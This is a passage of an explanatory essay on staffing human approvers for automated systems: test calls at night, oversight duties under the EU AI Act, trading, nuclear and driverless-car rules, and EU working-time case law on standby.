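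Test calls at night wake people who may then have to make a real decision while tired. The targeted plan above includes 20 weeknight calls a year, or three or four per approver in a team of six. This seems tolerable if the company explains the purpose in advance and lets people start late the next morning. In a team of two, each approver would get ten calls, and some might reasonably ask to leave the rota.

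A test call at 20:00 or on a Saturday afternoon can reveal many faults without waking anyone, such as an outdated phone number, an expired password or a security key left at the office. The company can fix these first, then use calls between 23:00 and 07:00 only to test whether people wake up and can think clearly. It can also count real night requests as tests and make fewer test calls after a busy month.

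Excusing anyone who was woken by a real request that week is considerate, but it makes the results look slightly too good because the most tired approvers don't take the test. A company could still excuse them and keep this in mind when reading the figures.

How managers use the results matters at least as much as the number of calls. If a missed call costs someone a bonus, approvers will warn each other about tests and argue over every failure. At Beaver Valley, the main remedy was to give the technicians pagers and phones; blaming the 11 who were late would not have helped the next message reach them.

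## What do laws require of on-call staff and of those who rely on them?

Some laws require a person to be available while an automated system runs, and others limit how much of an employee's time an employer can claim. A shorter response deadline makes it easier to comply with the first kind but harder to comply with the second, because an approver who must answer within minutes at night may legally be at work even while asleep.

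### The EU AI Act: competent people, but no hours

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An amendment extended companies' original compliance deadline of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

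The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the main rule on oversight, requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

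Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets staffing hours or a response deadline for overseers. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for biometric identification, where two people must separately check a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

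This flexibility is partly sensible, because oversight has to match the risk. A rejected job applicant can usually wait until Monday for a person to review the decision, but a patient whose medical device is failing can't. However, it is hard to know when a company has done enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that there is no clear standard for effective oversight and that tests of compliance will probably be complex. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often assume that an organisation chart satisfies Article 26. But a chart doesn't show who is on duty at 03:00, so it doesn't establish even nominal coverage.

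Article 26 also requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An inspector could calculate response times from the logs if they record when the system requested a decision and when somebody answered, but neither article requires logs to include those times.

Article 26 does set one deadline for seeking approval. Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect must generally ask a judge or another authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data. They can therefore use the system before getting approval, provided they can undo the result. The 48-hour limit applies only to the request, so the authority may take longer to answer.

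Many of the AI agents in earlier sections probably fall outside these duties. High-risk status depends mainly on what a system is for, and cleaning up a company's databases doesn't obviously match any of the listed uses, however much damage a mistake could do.

### Algorithmic trading: an alert within five seconds

The EU has stricter rules for investment firms whose software places orders automatically. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires these firms to monitor their automated trading in real time during all the hours when they send orders. Both the trader in charge and a risk team must do this monitoring, and the risk team must be able to challenge the trader and not report to them. The regulation requires a "sufficient" number of skilled staff but does not specify how many.

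The regulation sets a time limit for the monitoring software, which must raise an alert within five seconds. Staff must respond "in a timely manner" and act as soon as possible, though the regulation's introduction allows for reasonable expense. When the yen jumped 3% in about 30 seconds in 2019, a five-second alert would have left staff about 25 seconds to understand it and respond, so they could have followed the rules and still acted too late.

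The regulation therefore also requires automatic limits. Software must block orders that are too large or too far from the expected price. If a trading strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. The law thus sets a safe default for when the employee never answers, because the system stays off. Firms must also be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, which addresses the danger of many firms withdrawing at once.

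Another provision requires firms to periodically test how they contact staff outside trading hours, to ensure that people with enough authority can reach each other in time during an emergency. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such requirement. The testing requirement is weak because "periodically" sets no minimum frequency. A firm that made one test call a year would need 30 years of successful calls to rule out a failure rate above 10%.

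### Nuclear control rooms: a minimum crew

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a rule in 1983, 10 CFR 50.54(m), that requires nuclear plants to keep a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times. The rule needs no time limit for reaching the plant because the crew is already there.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a breach at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. On 28 November 1994, while the reactor was producing power, both reactor operators on shift left the control room. A senior operator stayed behind with three unlicensed trainees. One of the trainees realised that no licensed operator was supervising him, and the senior operator paged one to come back. The crew had been below the legal minimum for about four minutes.

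Four people were in the room, so a headcount would have shown nothing wrong. Response times would not have revealed the breach either, because no emergency occurred in those four minutes. The crew rule gave the trainee a reason to notice the problem before anyone needed the missing operators, which is a considerable advantage in an industry where emergencies are rare and one late response could be disastrous.

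The disadvantage of a fixed number is that it suits a particular kind of plant. In its guidance on exemptions from the rule, the NRC expects automation and new reactor designs to change the size of crews. Under newer American rules (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), applicants for some types of plant propose their own numbers in a staffing plan. The plan must also explain how the crew will get help from an engineer in situations that their procedures and training don't cover. A small crew with an expert to call may be adequate, but the regulator then has to judge the argument of a company that saves money by employing fewer people.

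### Driverless cars: 30 seconds to answer

California sets the clearest response time. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies that run driverless cars to keep a telephone line open for emergency services whenever one of their cars is on a public road. Since 1 July 2026, a person has had to answer within 30 seconds. Before that limit took effect, a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

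The law also requires whoever answers to know the situation of all the company's cars on public roads and be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it, so a company cannot meet the limit with a receptionist. Passenger cars must also have a voice link that connects emergency crews to such a person within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that if officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

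These limits cover only the start of a response. The statute gives no deadline for moving a car that is blocking a fire engine, or for the last car to leave a closed area. A company could answer in ten seconds, take 20 minutes to clear the road, and still meet the 30-second limit. Enforcement also depends partly on companies certifying their own compliance, which the state requires before it renews a passenger-car permit.

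California DMV rules require companies to explain how they decide how many remote assistants must be available at a given time, but the state sets no minimum number. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the same rules to commercial services. Companies must also monitor their driverless cars over both a main and a backup network, and describe what a car will do if its connection fails. Rogers had no independent backup of this kind when its own network went down.

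The rules on fatigue are less complete. Companies must assess the risk of fatigue for remote drivers, who control a car from a distance, and the law limits the hours of those who drive heavy trucks. The section on remote assistants, who only advise the car, has no equivalent rules. An exhausted assistant can still give bad advice, and so can an exhausted approver.

| Rule | Hours | Number of people | Response time |
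|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight must be possible while the system is in use | Two to verify a biometric identification, otherwise none given | None for overseers |
| EU trading regulation | While the firm sends orders, with staff contactable at all times | "Sufficient" | Five seconds for alerts, none for people |
| US nuclear crew rule | At all times | A fixed minimum of licensed operators | None |
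| California driverless-car law | Whenever a car is on a public road | None given | 30 seconds to answer, two minutes to direct the fleet |

### A firefighter's eight minutes

Laws that limit availability aim to protect employees' rest. In the EU, the Working Time Directive limits work to an average of 48 hours a week and generally requires 11 consecutive hours of rest each day. Standby is hard to fit into these rules because a person may be on call all night and do no work.

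The leading case began in the Belgian town of Nivelles, where Rudy Matzak was a volunteer firefighter. The town required volunteers on standby to be able to reach the fire station within eight minutes in normal traffic. In 2009 Matzak sued for pay for his years of service, including standby. A Brussels court asked the EU's highest court whether the time he spent on call at home was working time.

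In *Ville de Nivelles v Rudy Matzak* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that all of Matzak's standby was working time because he had to stay at home and respond within eight minutes, which severely restricted what else he could do. The court treats time as either work or rest, regardless of how hard someone works, so a quiet night on call can count in full. If employees only have to be reachable, they can largely spend the time as they like, and only the time they spend dealing with calls is work.

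The ruling is harder to apply to other cases because the court's understanding of the facts differed from the town's regulation. The regulation, as quoted in the judgment, let volunteers be anywhere within eight minutes of the station. The court understood that Matzak had to be at home, but left the Belgian court to check the facts. An employer in a later case could argue that its staff have more freedom than the court thought Matzak had.

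The ruling also did not settle what Matzak should be paid, because the directive protects health and safety and generally leaves wages to national law. A country may therefore set different pay rules for standby than for ordinary work. Countries can't change the directive's definition of working time, even for firefighters, although they may relax some of the rest rules for emergency services.

### Is 20 minutes short enough?

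After the ruling, CESI, a confederation of European trade unions, asked whether a 15- or 30-minute deadline would count too. CESI's *New judgements on stand-by schemes and working time* reports that the court refined its test three years later in two cases. One concerned a technician at a Slovenian television transmitter who had to be able to return to work within an hour. The other concerned a firefighter in the German town of Offenbach who had 20 minutes to reach the town boundary in uniform.

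The court told national judges to ask whether the employer's demands, taken together, very significantly limit how the employee can use on-call time. Judges should consider how often calls come on average and how quickly the employee must respond, though the court set no threshold in minutes. Inconveniences that the employer does not impose, such as a lack of things to do near a remote mountain site, don't count.

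A case from Dublin later in 2021 shows how much the other conditions matter. A part-time firefighter had to reach his station within ten minutes, only two more than Matzak had. But he could work as a taxi driver while on standby, could choose where to be, and had to attend only three-quarters of calls. The court indicated that his standby was not working time if these freedoms were real.

Unlike all these people, an on-call approver may be able to do the job from anywhere. A five-minute deadline is less restrictive if they can answer by phone from a restaurant than if they need a laptop and a secure connection at home. Employers therefore have a reason to put the approve button on a phone, which makes it more important to delay approvals from someone who has just woken up.

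The number of calls can also change the legal position, even if the rota stays the same. Suppose approvers get one call a month, and the company then starts running agents overnight that send three requests a night. Even with the same deadline, a court would have a much stronger reason to treat the standby as work.

### What a short deadline does to the rota

An invented example shows how much this classification matters. A software company in Belgium has employees who each work 40 hours a week in the office. One of them at a time covers the other 128 hours from home and takes three half-hour calls a week. The company pays €30 an hour for work and an allowance of €3 an hour for standby that counts as rest.

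| | Reachable by phone, one hour to respond | Must stay at home, eight minutes to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Working time outside office hours | 1.5 hours a week | 128 hours a week |
| Smallest team that keeps to the 48-hour average | 1 | 16 |
| Weekly cost | €425 | €3,840 |

The second column assumes that a court counts the standby as working time, as Matzak's was. Each employee has eight hours a week to spare before reaching the 48-hour limit, so covering 128 hours takes 16 employees, before allowing for holidays. In the first column, one person would be enough by this measure alone, but nobody could sensibly be on call every night of the year, and night calls would interrupt their daily rest.

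The cost in the second column also assumes full pay for every hour of working time. National law might allow a lower rate for standby, but those hours would still not count as rest. An employee who works until 17:00, spends the night on such standby and returns at 09:00 has legally had no rest. The company would have to give them the next day off or divide the night between several people.

At that point standby loses most of its advantage, because an approver asleep at home uses up as many working hours as one awake at a desk. The 128 hours amount to 3.2 full-time jobs before allowing for leave, so a small team would probably do better to hire people for night shifts or open a second site in another time zone.

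Removing the need for a short deadline is often cheaper. A request that can safely wait an hour, or until morning, doesn't need an approver who can reach a keyboard within eight minutes. A company that sets the same short deadline for every request pays for fast responses that most requests don't need.

Article 26 of the AI Act leaves an organisation's other duties under EU and national law in place, so a company can't use its duty to oversee an AI system to justify exceeding these limits on working hours.

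### The right to disconnect

Some countries also protect employees from calls when they are not on duty. Since August 2024, Australian employees have been able to refuse to read or answer messages from their employer outside working hours unless the refusal is unreasonable. The rule took effect for small businesses a year later. Whether a refusal is unreasonable depends on the reason for the contact, how disruptive it is, the employee's role and personal circumstances, and whether the employer pays them to be available.

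Because of this last factor, the law should cause little trouble for a rota whose staff are properly paid. An approver who has agreed to be on call on Saturday night and receives an allowance for it would probably find it hard to justify ignoring an urgent alarm. The law matters more for people who aren't on the rota. Many companies have an expert whom everyone calls when the official approver is stuck. If that expert is not on call, they may be entitled not to answer, and even a willing expert may be unreachable, for example on a plane.

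Since 2017, France has instead required larger employers to negotiate with staff representatives about the right to disconnect. In either country, a company that relies on a particular person at night should pay that person to be on call, and its gate should not escalate to anyone else outside their working hours. The listed escalation chain may be shorter as a result, but the company had no right to count on the people removed.

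### A named person or a measured response?

Laws that require availability tend to specify either who must be responsible or how quickly someone must respond. The AI Act specifies who is responsible. The main advantage of this approach is that it covers training and authority, which response times don't measure. An overseer with both can refuse an action that looks routine, and afterwards everyone knows who made the decision. The rule also works for systems as different as hiring software and medical devices, for which no single deadline would make sense. An inspector can check names and training records in an afternoon, without waiting for an emergency.

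That convenience is also the weakness of the approach, because a document can correctly name the staff on duty and the company can still fail. Optus had qualified engineers on duty and Skyguide had two controllers on its rota on the nights they failed.

California's 30-second rule is much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because a city official can call the line at 03:00 on Christmas Day and time the answer. Timed calls can reveal failures caused by dead phones, sick employees or overloaded teams without the regulator having to predict them, and the company can decide whether to respond by hiring staff or running fewer cars. The results are meaningful only if there are enough calls or tests, particularly on holidays.

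Response deadlines can also encourage careless approvals, since a company under pressure to answer every request within five minutes can meet the target by approving them all. California reduces this danger by specifying what the person who answers must know and be able to do. Its rule also concerns emergency crews, who usually know what they need. An approver who has to work out whether a deletion is safe needs more protection from being rushed. For that job, a law could set a deadline for refusing or pausing the action but none for approving it.

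The two approaches work better together, as the nuclear and trading rules partly show. A regulator could require a competent person with the authority to stop the system, and also require the company to report how often someone answered by the deadline, with nights and holidays listed separately. It should also ask what the system does when nobody answers.

The response deadline also affects whether on-call time counts as work. California's rule in effect requires staff who are awake and on shift, because nobody can reliably answer within 30 seconds from bed. A deadline of an hour usually leaves people free to live normally while on call. Deadlines of roughly 5 to 30 minutes are the most troublesome, because a company can rely on people at home to meet them, but a court may find them short enough to count the whole night as work.
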